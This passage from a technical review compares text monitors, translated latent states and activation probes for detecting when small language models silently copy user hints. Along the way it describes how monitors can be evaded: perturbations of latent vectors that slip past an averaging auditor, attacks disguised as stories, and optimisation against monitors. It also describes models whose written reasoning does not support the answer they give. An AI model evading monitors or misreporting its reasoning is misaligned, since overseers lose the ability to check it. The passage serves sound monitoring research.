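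Neither Mirtaheri and Belkin nor Chan and colleagues ran such a test, and both groups say the causal role of what their probes detect is still an open question. Ramjee also leaves interventions to future work.

A probe can be useful for monitoring without proof that the model uses the information the probe reads, as long as that information stays correlated with the behavior being monitored. If hard questions and hint-reliance always occur together, a probe for difficulty will detect hint-reliance just as well. It will fail when the correlation breaks, for instance if the model begins to copy hints on questions it could easily solve.

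## The four traces compared on one monitoring task

Probes and trained text monitors can score well at detecting hint-reliance by learning which questions a model tends to get wrong. Researchers need to run different monitors on the same answers to find out what a trace adds beyond that. Ferreira and colleagues did so with four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (no reasoning, explicit reasoning, CODI and SIM-CoT), using arithmetic problems from GSM8k and commonsense questions from ECQA.

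### One question, two prompts

Each model answers every question twice. Suppose John writes 20 pages a day and has to write three books of 400 pages each, which takes 60 days. The first prompt contains only the problem. In the second, the user adds that the answer might be 60 and asks what the model thinks. If $\hat y_0$ is the answer to the first prompt and $\hat y_1$ the answer to the second, the label is

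$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y_1 \neq \hat y_0 \text{ and } \hat y_1 = y_{\text{hint}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor receives only the second run and has to predict $Y$. With a hint of 60, the label works as follows:

| Answer without hint | Answer with hint | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | 0 |

Because the hint is always correct, $Y = 1$ means the model gets the question wrong without the hint and right with it. Wrong hints would have made detection too easy, since the models rarely choose a particular wrong answer without a hint.

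The label records whether the hint made a difference, but a model can copy a hint it didn't need. If it copies 60 from the hint without attempting a problem it would have solved anyway, $Y$ is 0. A monitor that detected copying perfectly would get this case wrong, while one that predicted whether the model could solve the problem alone would get it right.

### Training the models to follow hints

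The original models were poor test subjects because several of them made little use of the hint. Ferreira and colleagues measure this with the *total effect*, which is how much more often a model gives the hinted answer when the hint is there:

$$\text{TE} = P(\hat y_1 = y_{\text{hint}}) - P(\hat y_0 = y_{\text{hint}})$$

With correct hints, this is the rise in accuracy. On GSM8k, it was negative for CODI, whose accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. The extra sentence may have confused CODI, which was trained only on plain word problems.

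The researchers therefore trained each model further on a mixture of prompts with and without hints. For GSM8k, 80% of the prompts had a correct hint. For ECQA, 20% to 27% had a correct hint, 3% to 10% had a wrong one, and the rest had none. Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Model | GSM8k, no hint | GSM8k, hint | GSM8k, hint, after training | ECQA, no hint | ECQA, hint | ECQA, hint, after training |
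|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5 | 47.5 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 97.0 |
| Explicit reasoning | 61.9 | 58.7 | 98.6 | 62.9 | 86.4 | 95.5 |
| CODI | 55.5 | 30.7 | 94.5 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 96.3 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 29.5 | 93.4 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 98.8 |

The models still solved problems without a hint about as well as before, with accuracy falling by at most 2.4 percentage points. The researchers ran the training three times per model and saved a checkpoint whenever the total effect had grown by more than three points. This gave them models that followed hints occasionally, often or nearly always.

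### Scores on arithmetic

Every fine-tuned text monitor receives the question, the hint and the answer. Monitors for the model with explicit reasoning also receive its written steps, and some monitors for the latent models also receive the logit-lens lists or the decoder's text. The attention probe reads the activations at the answer tokens. A simple baseline rule flags every answer that matches the hint.

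Ferreira and colleagues report average AUROCs on a second dataset for each task, along with the change from the first. Subtracting the change gives the average on the first dataset. For GSM8k, this arithmetic yields the following scores, which rounding may have shifted by 0.01:

| Monitor | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches hint | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
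| Native output, prompted monitor | – | 0.88 | – | – |
| Native output, fine-tuned monitor | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Logit-lens text, fine-tuned monitor | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Decoder text, fine-tuned monitor | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| Activations at the answer, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Comparisons within a column are the safest because they concern the same model, while the mix of checkpoints differs across columns. By the end of training, the total effect on GSM8k was about 74 points for the model with no reasoning and about 40 for the others.

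Within each latent model, adding the logit-lens lists to the bare answer raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. A trained monitor can use these lists even though a person might find them hard to read. Decoder text raises SIM-CoT's AUROC only to 0.83, although it translates the same latent states as the lists, except for the one at the begin-of-thought marker. The decoder's equations seem to leave out information that the token lists contain.

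SIM-CoT and CODI have the same scores for native output, logit-lens text and activations, so SIM-CoT's supervision of individual steps doesn't make it easier to monitor than CODI.

The probe scores 0.90 or 0.91 for every model. For the model with explicit reasoning, it does no better than the text monitor. Access to the activations matters most for the latent models, whose native output is only an answer, but even for them the logit lens comes within 0.01 of the probe.

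### Scores on commonsense questions

The same arithmetic gives a different ranking for ECQA:

| Monitor | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches hint | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Native output, prompted monitor | – | 0.67 | – | – |
| Native output, fine-tuned monitor | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Logit-lens text, fine-tuned monitor | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
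| Decoder text, fine-tuned monitor | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Activations at the answer, probe | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, the fine-tuned text monitor does worst on the model that writes out its reasoning, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.71 to 0.79 on models that write only an answer. The written steps are therefore of little use here, but this doesn't prove that they mislead the monitor, because the models also differ in which questions they can answer alone.

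Translating the latent states into logit-lens or decoder text doesn't help either, and changes the scores by at most 0.02 compared with the bare answer. This fits the samples of that text, which are mostly uninformative.

The probe does much better than text for three of the models, by 0.23 for the model with no reasoning and by 0.13 for CODI and the explicit-reasoning model. But SIM-CoT's probe scores 0.78, slightly below two of its text monitors. Activations are therefore the most reliable trace overall in this experiment.

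### Answers that contradict the reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to contradictions between the written steps and the answer. In one GSM8k response, the model writes `7*1.5=10.5`, `10.5-3=7.5` and `90/7.5=12`, but answers 13, the number in the hint.

They counted a contradiction on GSM8k when the answer differed from the result of the last step, and on ECQA when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. In one ECQA case, the reasoning places a comforter in the bedroom, but the model answers "living room". The shares of responses with a contradiction were:

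| Task | Hint-reliant responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| ECQA | 0.26 | 0.07 |

These shares account for most of the text monitors' success. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of positive cases it flags and the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. A rule that flagged every contradiction would score (0.79 + 0.96) / 2, or about 0.88, on GSM8k, the same as the prompted monitor. On ECQA, it would score about 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the prompted monitor.

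The match on GSM8k depends on precise instructions in the prompt, which tells the monitor to answer "yes" when, for example, the final answer doesn't follow from the computed steps. Writing such instructions requires knowing how a behaviour shows up in the text.

Contradictions are likely in arithmetic because a wrong calculation rarely ends in the hinted number by chance. They are less likely in commonsense reasoning, where a model can write a plausible sentence in favour of almost any option. In about three-quarters of the hint-reliant ECQA responses, the reasoning mentioned the hinted option.

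The extra training may also have encouraged the model to give answers that contradict its written calculations. If the prompts with hints kept their usual worked solutions, the model learned to write an ordinary calculation and then give the hinted answer, whether or not the calculation had succeeded. A model that had learned to use hints another way, such as through rewards for correct answers, might adjust the steps to fit the hinted answer.

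To test their explanation, Ferreira and colleagues created contradictions in the ECQA data by replacing the reasoning in each hint-reliant response with reasoning from a random question. The fine-tuned monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which shows that the monitor responds to contradictions when there are enough of them.

The test doesn't measure how well the monitor would detect subtler mismatches. Only the hint-reliant responses received unrelated reasoning, so a monitor could score well by flagging anything off-topic. A perfect detector of contradictions would have scored about 0.97, assuming that nearly all the swapped responses contained one. The monitor fell well short, perhaps because its training included too few such cases.

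### How a bare answer can score 0.87

The fine-tuned monitors score 0.71 to 0.87 on models that write only an answer, even though there are no written steps for the answer to contradict. Part of this performance comes from the baseline rule. If the answer doesn't match the hint, the case can't be hint-reliant, so the monitor can safely rank it last.

The rest depends on telling the matching answers apart. Let $f$ be the share of negative cases in which the answer matches the hint, and let $A$ be the monitor's AUROC among matching answers only. If the monitor ranks all other answers last, then

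$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - f) + fA$$

The baseline rule can't separate matching answers, so its $A$ is 0.5. On GSM8k, its score of 0.74 for the model with no reasoning implies that $f$ is 0.52, and its score of 0.62 for CODI implies that $f$ is 0.76. Putting the fine-tuned monitors' scores of 0.87 and 0.81 into the formula gives an $A$ of about 0.75 for both models. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over many checkpoints, but it suggests that the bare answers of the model with no reasoning are no more revealing than CODI's. Its overall score is higher because fewer of its negative cases match the hint.

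When the answer matches the hint, the output only repeats something already in the prompt, so any information that separates hint-reliant cases from the others must come from the question and the hint. The monitor most likely learns to judge whether the model would have solved the problem unaided, which is what the label records when the answer matches a correct hint. The model can probably solve a problem with one step and small numbers, but probably not one with five steps.

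This is an inference, because Ferreira and colleagues didn't include a monitor that receives only the question and the hint. Such a monitor would show how much of each score comes from the trace.

Other research makes the inference plausible. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether three Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters would solve maths problems. With greedy decoding, question length alone gave average AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.73, and a linear model based on word frequencies gave 0.63 to 0.68. A fine-tuned language model can use the problem's meaning as well as its length and word frequencies, so an $A$ of 0.75 seems realistic.

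Activations can carry the same information. The linear probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues applied before the models started writing reached 0.68 to 0.84 on the same maths problems. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained similar probes on trivia questions in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would answer correctly on other knowledge datasets. The probe for hint-reliance may therefore detect that the model couldn't have answered the question alone, without detecting that it copied the hint.

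Adding the logit-lens lists raises CODI's $A$ on GSM8k from about 0.75 to about 0.86, so they must contain useful information that the question and the hint lack. The lists could contradict the answer, for instance by containing a result of 40 when the answer is 60. A monitor could also learn that orderly lists tend to accompany problems the model can solve, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found when they extracted verified solutions far more often for correct answers than for wrong ones.

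### Reading only the reasoning

The main comparison gives the probe only the answer tokens. To test whether the reasoning itself carries the signal, Ferreira and colleagues ran another comparison in which the probe read only activations from the written or latent steps, and the text monitors received only the written steps or the logit-lens lists.

On GSM8k, text monitors mostly did better than activation monitors for the model with explicit reasoning, but activation monitors did better for the models with latent reasoning.

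This pattern makes sense given what each monitor can read. To spot a contradiction in a written calculation, a monitor has to compare the last result with the hint. A language model can do this easily, but the probe only adds up scores for individual tokens, so it depends on the target model having already made the comparison. With latent states, the text monitor reads only the top ten tokens for each state, while the probe reads the full vector.

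On ECQA, activations had some advantage, but scores were generally lower. The reasoning steps in commonsense questions seem to contain less evidence, in any form, that the model relied on a hint. For most of the models, the evidence is clearest at the answer.

### Transfer to new questions

Ferreira and colleagues then tested the same monitors on datasets they hadn't been trained on. For arithmetic, the new dataset was SVAMP, another set of word problems. Most scores fell slightly. The largest drops among the trained monitors were for SIM-CoT's logit-lens text, from 0.89 to 0.79, and decoder text, from 0.83 to 0.74. All the monitors still beat the baseline rule. The probe held up best, with scores between 0.85 and 0.91, and the fine-tuned monitor on written reasoning scored 0.89.

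For commonsense, they used SIQA, which asks about people's feelings and motives in social situations. The scores, with the change from ECQA in brackets, were:

| Monitor | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches hint | 0.60 (+0.02) | 0.56 (0.00) | 0.60 (+0.01) | 0.63 (+0.06) |
| Native output, prompted monitor | – | 0.62 (−0.05) | – | – |
| Native output, fine-tuned monitor | 0.67 (−0.04) | 0.64 (−0.04) | 0.64 (−0.14) | 0.62 (−0.17) |
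| Logit-lens text, fine-tuned monitor | – | – | 0.63 (−0.14) | 0.57 (−0.20) |
| Decoder text, fine-tuned monitor | – | – | – | 0.63 (−0.17) |
| Activations at the answer, probe | 0.88 (−0.06) | 0.76 (−0.05) | 0.74 (−0.17) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

For SIM-CoT, no monitor does better than checking whether the answer matches the hint, and the probe performs close to chance. CODI's probe still beats the baseline, but by less than half its earlier margin.

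The models still followed hints. On SIQA, the fully trained versions answered about half the questions correctly without a hint and at least 96% with one. This behaviour carried over almost completely to the new questions, but many of the monitors meant to detect it failed to carry over.

This failure would be unsurprising if the text monitors had mainly learned which ECQA questions a model gets wrong. Signs of difficulty in arithmetic, such as many steps, apply to any set of word problems. Commonsense questions have no obvious equivalent, and knowing that a model is bad at questions about household objects won't help predict its errors on questions about embarrassment. SIQA also has three options per question instead of five, which changes how often a guess is right.

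That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe for the model with no reasoning still scores 0.88 on SIQA. That probe must use something more general than the topics in ECQA, possibly a signal for whether the model knows the answer, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found to transfer between datasets. It is unclear why the equivalent probe for SIM-CoT did not pick up a similar signal.

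### Task, access and type of reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is explicit or latent. Their GSM8k results support this well. The probe's score varies by only 0.01 between the four models, while using activations instead of the bare answer raises the score by 0.09 for both latent models.

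The commonsense results support it less clearly. On ECQA, the probe's score ranges from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the model, a spread as large as the typical gain from using activations instead of text (0.16). On SIQA, the spread is 0.35. On these questions, how a model learned to reason seems to matter about as much as access to its activations.

The results still support the narrower conclusion that latent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor than explicit reasoning. On ECQA, CODI is easier to monitor than the explicit model, whether from native output or from activations. The weak result is specific to SIM-CoT and may be due to poor training on a small dataset. For GSM8k, the researchers used published versions of both latent models, which had been trained on far more examples than the versions they trained themselves for ECQA.

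It is hard to say which property of the task matters, because the two tasks differ in the amount of training data, the share of prompts with hints, the form of the answer and how tightly the answer constrains the reasoning. The analysis of contradictions is good evidence that the last of these matters for written reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about latent reasoning.

Latent states may reveal little on ECQA because the models don't need them to answer its questions. Ferreira and colleagues raise this possibility and cite studies by Dilgren and Wiegreffe and by Cui and colleagues, but both studies used arithmetic and artificial logic problems, not commonsense questions.

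Closer evidence comes from a different multiple-choice test, MMLU. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed at a similar level when Coconut's latent states were swapped between questions, whereas swapping written steps cut it to between about 20% and 40%. The accuracy figures on ECQA fit this result, because the model with no reasoning does best, at 68.3%, and the one with explicit reasoning does worst, at 62.9%. If the latent states play no part in choosing the answer, the lack of useful text in them is not evidence that they would hide reasoning the model depends on.

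The experiment also covers only one kind of hint, a correct answer suggested by the user. Mirtaheri and Belkin used three kinds and created a prompt for every answer option, so most of their hints were wrong. Their models, which had no special training to follow hints, switched to the hinted option much more often on commonsense questions than on algebra. Commonsense questions may therefore be both where models are most easily swayed and where their written reasoning reveals this least. Mirtaheri and Belkin also caution that models may process correct and misleading hints differently.

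Training the models to follow hints is a more serious limitation. It was necessary for a fair comparison, since the original CODI and SIM-CoT hardly benefited from hints or were even harmed by them. But hint-following learned in brief training may leave a simpler trace than hint-following that develops gradually alongside a model's other abilities. The explicit model's accuracy on ECQA rose by 23.5 points with a hint even before the extra training, so testing the monitors on that version would show whether they also detect hint-reliance that nobody trained into the model on purpose.

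Finally, all the findings here come from a single base model with about a billion parameters. Its written reasoning is unusually simple, averaging about three equations per GSM8k problem and two sentences per ECQA question. In a chain that short, the last result is easy to find and compare with the answer. A large reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, try several approaches and abandon some of them, so a difference between one of its intermediate results and the final answer is much weaker evidence that the model used a hint.

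## What text and vectors each cost and reveal

In the hint experiment, text monitors sometimes matched or slightly beat the activation probe, even though the model computes everything it writes from its activations. Information theory limits what such text can contain, but not how well a particular monitor can use the text or the vectors.

### The limit on translated text

Let $B$ be the behaviour a monitor is looking for, $h$ a hidden state and $T$ a text that some fixed procedure computes from $h$. The *data-processing inequality* is

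$$I(B; T) \le I(B; h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. For someone who already has $h$, the text adds nothing about $B$, so $h$ and $T$ together are exactly as informative as $h$ alone. The text alone can't be more informative than the two together. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives this argument for any case in which $T$ depends on $B$ only through $h$. It therefore also covers text that a program samples at random.

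A logit-lens list or an autoencoder's description can lose information about the behaviour that the activation contains, but it can't add any. Knowledge from the verbaliser's own training may make a description more plausible, but it can't provide information about the target that the activation lacks.

Translating a residual activation into text can lose a lot of information. A token carries at most about 17 bits, so a list of ten tokens carries at most about 170 bits and a 500-token description about 8,500. One activation in Llama-3.2-1B has room for about 33,000 bits, as much as about 1,900 tokens. Text of these lengths can't hold most of what an activation could, but it may still include what a monitor needs. For example, a yes-or-no behaviour takes at most one bit to record, which fits in a single token.

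The inequality also applies only to text computed from the same state. In the main comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, the probe read activations at the answer, while the text monitors also received the question and the hint, so the monitors could do better without violating the inequality. Similarly, a long chain of thought comes from thousands of states and may contain steps that the activation at its end no longer represents.

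Monitors that read vectors also lose information if they compress the vectors first. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one 4-billion-parameter model passes its stored keys and values to another instead of writing a message. An auditor averages the vectors over each segment of the message. If an attacker adds an amount to one token's vector and subtracts it from another's in the same segment, the average stays the same, and so does the audit result. Changes of this kind made the receiving model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, without raising an alarm, in about 70% of test cases.

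### Information a reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with a measure that depends on the reader:

$$I_V(X \to B) = H_V(B) - H_V(B \mid X)$$

$V$ is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. $H_V(B \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach when predicting $B$ with access to $X$, and $H_V(B)$ is the lowest they can reach without it. If $V$ contains every possible method, the difference $H_V(B) - H_V(B \mid X)$ is the ordinary mutual information between $X$ and $B$.

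Processing can increase the information that a limited reader can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it until it is decrypted.

The same thing can happen with a latent state. Suppose the state holds either 30 or 40, and a monitor has to say whether it matches a candidate number, also 30 or 40, with all four combinations equally common. If the monitor can only add a score for the state to a score for the candidate, the scores of the two matching pairs, (30, 30) and (40, 40), add up to the same total as those of the two mismatched pairs, (30, 40) and (40, 30). The monitor therefore can't rank both matches above both mismatches, and its best strategy is to give every pair a 0.5 probability of matching. The state and the candidate together provide one bit of information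 about whether they match, but this monitor can use none of it.

If the logit lens turns the state into "30", a language model can compare it with the candidate without further training, because it learned to compare numbers during pretraining. A probe has to learn everything from its labelled examples.

### Different readers of the same states

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared several readers on latent states that the public CODI models, based on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, produced on GSM8k problems. One task was to pick the model's eventual answer from four numbers. Another was to tell whether a given number appeared as a result in the reference solution. The readers received the states, the task question and the candidates, but not the word problem, so they couldn't solve it themselves.

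The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over all latent steps:

| Reader | Final answer, GPT-2 | Value in solution, GPT-2 | Final answer, Llama | Value in solution, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the states | 35.9 | 49.8 | 39.1 | 50.1 |
| Linear probe | 53.4 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 50.1 |
| Attention probe | 65.4 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| LatentQA verbaliser | 76.8 | 76.3 | – | – |
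| Calibrated Latent Reader | 76.1 | 76.2 | 72.1 | 74.2 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time for the final answer and 50% for the value. Someone who tried only a linear probe would have concluded that the states contain nothing about the values in the solution. Wang and colleagues say the probe failed because the task needs a non-linear comparison between state and candidate, as in the matching example. The linear probe did slightly better than their own reader at predicting whether GPT-2 would be right if it answered immediately, a question that involves no candidates (AUROC 0.836 versus 0.830).

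That reader, the Calibrated Latent Reader (CLR), is a small transformer with 17 million parameters. It scores candidates as follows:

1. An adapter converts the latent states into vectors of the size CLR uses.
2. The transformer processes these with the question and the candidates. Each candidate can draw on the states and the question but not on the other candidates.
3. A small network $g$ scores each candidate $j$ from the transformer's vector for it, $v_j$, the most recent latent state $r$ and some numerical features of the candidate, $n_j$.
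4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{g(v_j,\, r,\, n_j)}}{\sum_i e^{g(v_i,\, r,\, n_i)}}$$

$g$ receives the state and the candidate together, so it can learn whether they match. Replacing it with a simpler product of the two lowered performance by 3.2 percentage points on GPT-2's final answers and 3.7 on Llama's.

The LatentQA verbaliser uses a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. It needed 437 to 648 times as much computation per question as CLR to reach nearly the same accuracy. Both were tested on closed questions, for which the verbaliser had trained on more than a million examples. The test didn't measure the verbaliser's ability to describe something that isn't among the candidates.

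CLR can also return a set of answers that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. To set the cut-off for including an answer, Wang and colleagues run CLR on $n$ further problems with known answers and record $1 - p$ for each right answer, where $p$ is that answer's probability. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position $0.9(n + 1)$, rounded up. With 19 problems, that is the 18th value. If that value is 0.8, a set includes every candidate with a probability of at least 0.2. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 would give a set of two, and 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 would give a set of one.

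On GPT-2's final answers, CLR's sets averaged 1.49 candidates and contained the right one 91.6% of the time. A small neural probe's sets averaged 2.16 candidates and contained the right one 92.0% of the time. A monitor could act on sets with a single candidate and send larger sets to a slower check. The 90% guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration problems. It also applies only on average, so errors may cluster in the cases that matter most. In 32 tests with a change of dataset, model or latent step, the share of sets containing the right candidate stayed within five percentage points of 90%.

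To use CLR on another model, Wang and colleagues kept the trained reader fixed and trained only a new adapter. With 100 to 300 labels from the new model, this did better than a neural probe or a CLR trained from scratch, for both tasks and in both directions between GPT-2 and Llama. Both models had learned CODI's method on the same kind of arithmetic, which probably made the transfer easier. CLR's accuracy on GPT-2's final answer fell from 76.1% to 72.4% when the question was phrased in an unfamiliar way.

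Another test suggests that these readers partly detect how hard a problem is. Across problems, they predicted whether the model would succeed with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.86. But when Wang and colleagues added noise to create several continuations of the same problem, the readers' rankings correlated at only about 0.1 with the continuations' success rates. Using the predictions to choose a continuation gave no statistically clear improvement over the model's normal answer. This fits the concern that a probe for hint-reliance may mainly detect difficult questions.

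### What each kind of monitor costs

Prompted text monitors need no labels, but fine-tuned monitors do, and using text doesn't reduce the number required. Ferreira and colleagues trained their probes and text monitors on the same 1,500 arithmetic problems or 1,090 commonsense questions. Labels for rare misbehaviour are scarcer, but *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports early evidence that a few positive cases may be enough if there are many negative ones. One of its tasks was spam detection, which is easy for a modern language model. According to the paper, the method may not work for new and complex kinds of misalignment.

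Only people who have the weights or run the model can obtain its hidden states, even if they plan to translate them into text. A developer could run a probe and share the score, but an outside auditor would have to trust that score.

Probes need little computation because the model has already produced the activations. But storing activations from six layers of Llama-3.2-1B takes about 25 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the token itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit into the accelerators' memory.

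A person can read a chain of thought and check whether its steps support the answer, though not whether the model left something out. Text made from hidden states is as easy to read but harder to check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that an autoencoder's training doesn't penalize false claims that lead to the same reconstruction as true ones. This holds whatever the size of the model. A probe produces a score instead of text, but researchers can measure its error rate on labelled cases, which is hard to do for an open-ended description.

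Text monitors are also easier to move to a new model, because the same monitor can read English from any model, whereas a probe needs at least a new adapter. Both may still perform worse on new material, as they often did on unfamiliar commonsense questions.

Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that both text monitors and activation monitors can degrade when developers optimise a model against them.

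| | Text the model writes | Text made from hidden states | Vectors read by a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | None for a prompted monitor, about 1,000 or more for the fine-tuned ones | None for the logit lens or an autoencoder | About 100 with transfer, otherwise often 1,000 or more |
| Unexpected behaviour | Visible if the model writes about it | Sometimes visible, often mixed with false details | Missed unless it resembles the labelled behaviour |
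| Checking by a person | Easy to read, but may omit the real reason | Easy to read, but hard to verify | Possible only through error rates |
| Compute | A language model reads each response | Little for the lens, a language model for each description | Very little, but storage is costly |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| New task | New prompt | New question or prompt | New labels |
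| New model | Often no change | No training for the lens, new training or an adapter for a verbaliser | New probe or adapter |

### A known behaviour with labels

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Experts can label examples, the definition is fairly stable, and the monitor has to check every request. Kramár and colleagues built probes for this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model than CODI's, and their work informed the monitoring Google now uses. The probes read Gemini's activations on the prompt, while the text monitors were Gemini models that read the prompt itself.

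The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same as a monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with the monitor's 0.3%. If attacks are rare, say 100 in a million prompts, the probe catches about 91 of them but also flags about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1.3% of its alarms are real.

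A language model could then read the 7,091 flagged prompts instead of the whole million. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 84 attacks and 21 false alarms would remain. But the two will often misclassify the same confusing prompts, so the gain would be smaller. Kramár and colleagues instead let the probe decide the clear cases and the language model decide the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide.

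The labels also have to cover the conditions in which the monitor will be used. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which reduced misses to 3%. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

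This kind of check is needed even when test-set scores are high. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a probe whose AUROC of 0.998 didn't establish that it had identified malicious content. It also lists a separate problem, which is that a monitor can become outdated when developers update the model.

The same two-stage design could work for a latent reasoning model that copies hints. A probe would check every answer, but a second monitor would have no written reasoning to read. On arithmetic, the monitor could use logit-lens lists, which improved detection in the hint experiment. On commonsense questions, where the lists didn't help, another test, such as rerunning the question without the hint, would be more useful.

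### An audit with no target fixed in advance

Now suppose an auditor has to find out whether a model does anything undesirable, without knowing that it copies numbers suggested by users. The auditor can't train a probe without a behaviour to label, so they need material from which to form a hypothesis.

If the model writes out arithmetic, ordinary reading may be enough. In the hint experiment, 79% of hint-reliant responses contained a contradiction, compared with 4% of the others. At those rates, if 10% of the model's responses rely on a hint, 50 responses would contain about four contradictions caused by hints and two with other causes. An auditor who checked the prompts would notice that most of the contradictory answers repeat a number from the user.

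With a CODI model, the auditor sees only the answers, so they would have to look for the same mismatch in logit-lens lists, which might contain 40 while the model answers 60. But these lists often have missing or unexpected numbers even when nothing is wrong, so the auditor would need many more cases to see a pattern.

Autoencoder descriptions could suggest less obvious problems, as they did when Anthropic traced replies in the wrong language to faulty training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether they can reveal such problems, including when a hint misled the model or when the model made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. Training an autoencoder for as long as its reconstructions improve may therefore make it a worse auditing tool.

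Finding rare behaviour can require a lot of text. If a behaviour occurs in one response in 1,000, an auditor has to sample about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the descriptions mention it in only half the cases, the number rises to about 6,000. At one 500-token description per response, that is 3 million tokens, which another language model would have to search. Describing several positions in each response multiplies the total.

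Once the auditor suspects that the model copies hints, they can test this without relying on the descriptions by removing the suggested numbers from the prompts and running the model again. The same runs also provide labels for training a probe, which the auditor can then apply to all the responses nobody has read.
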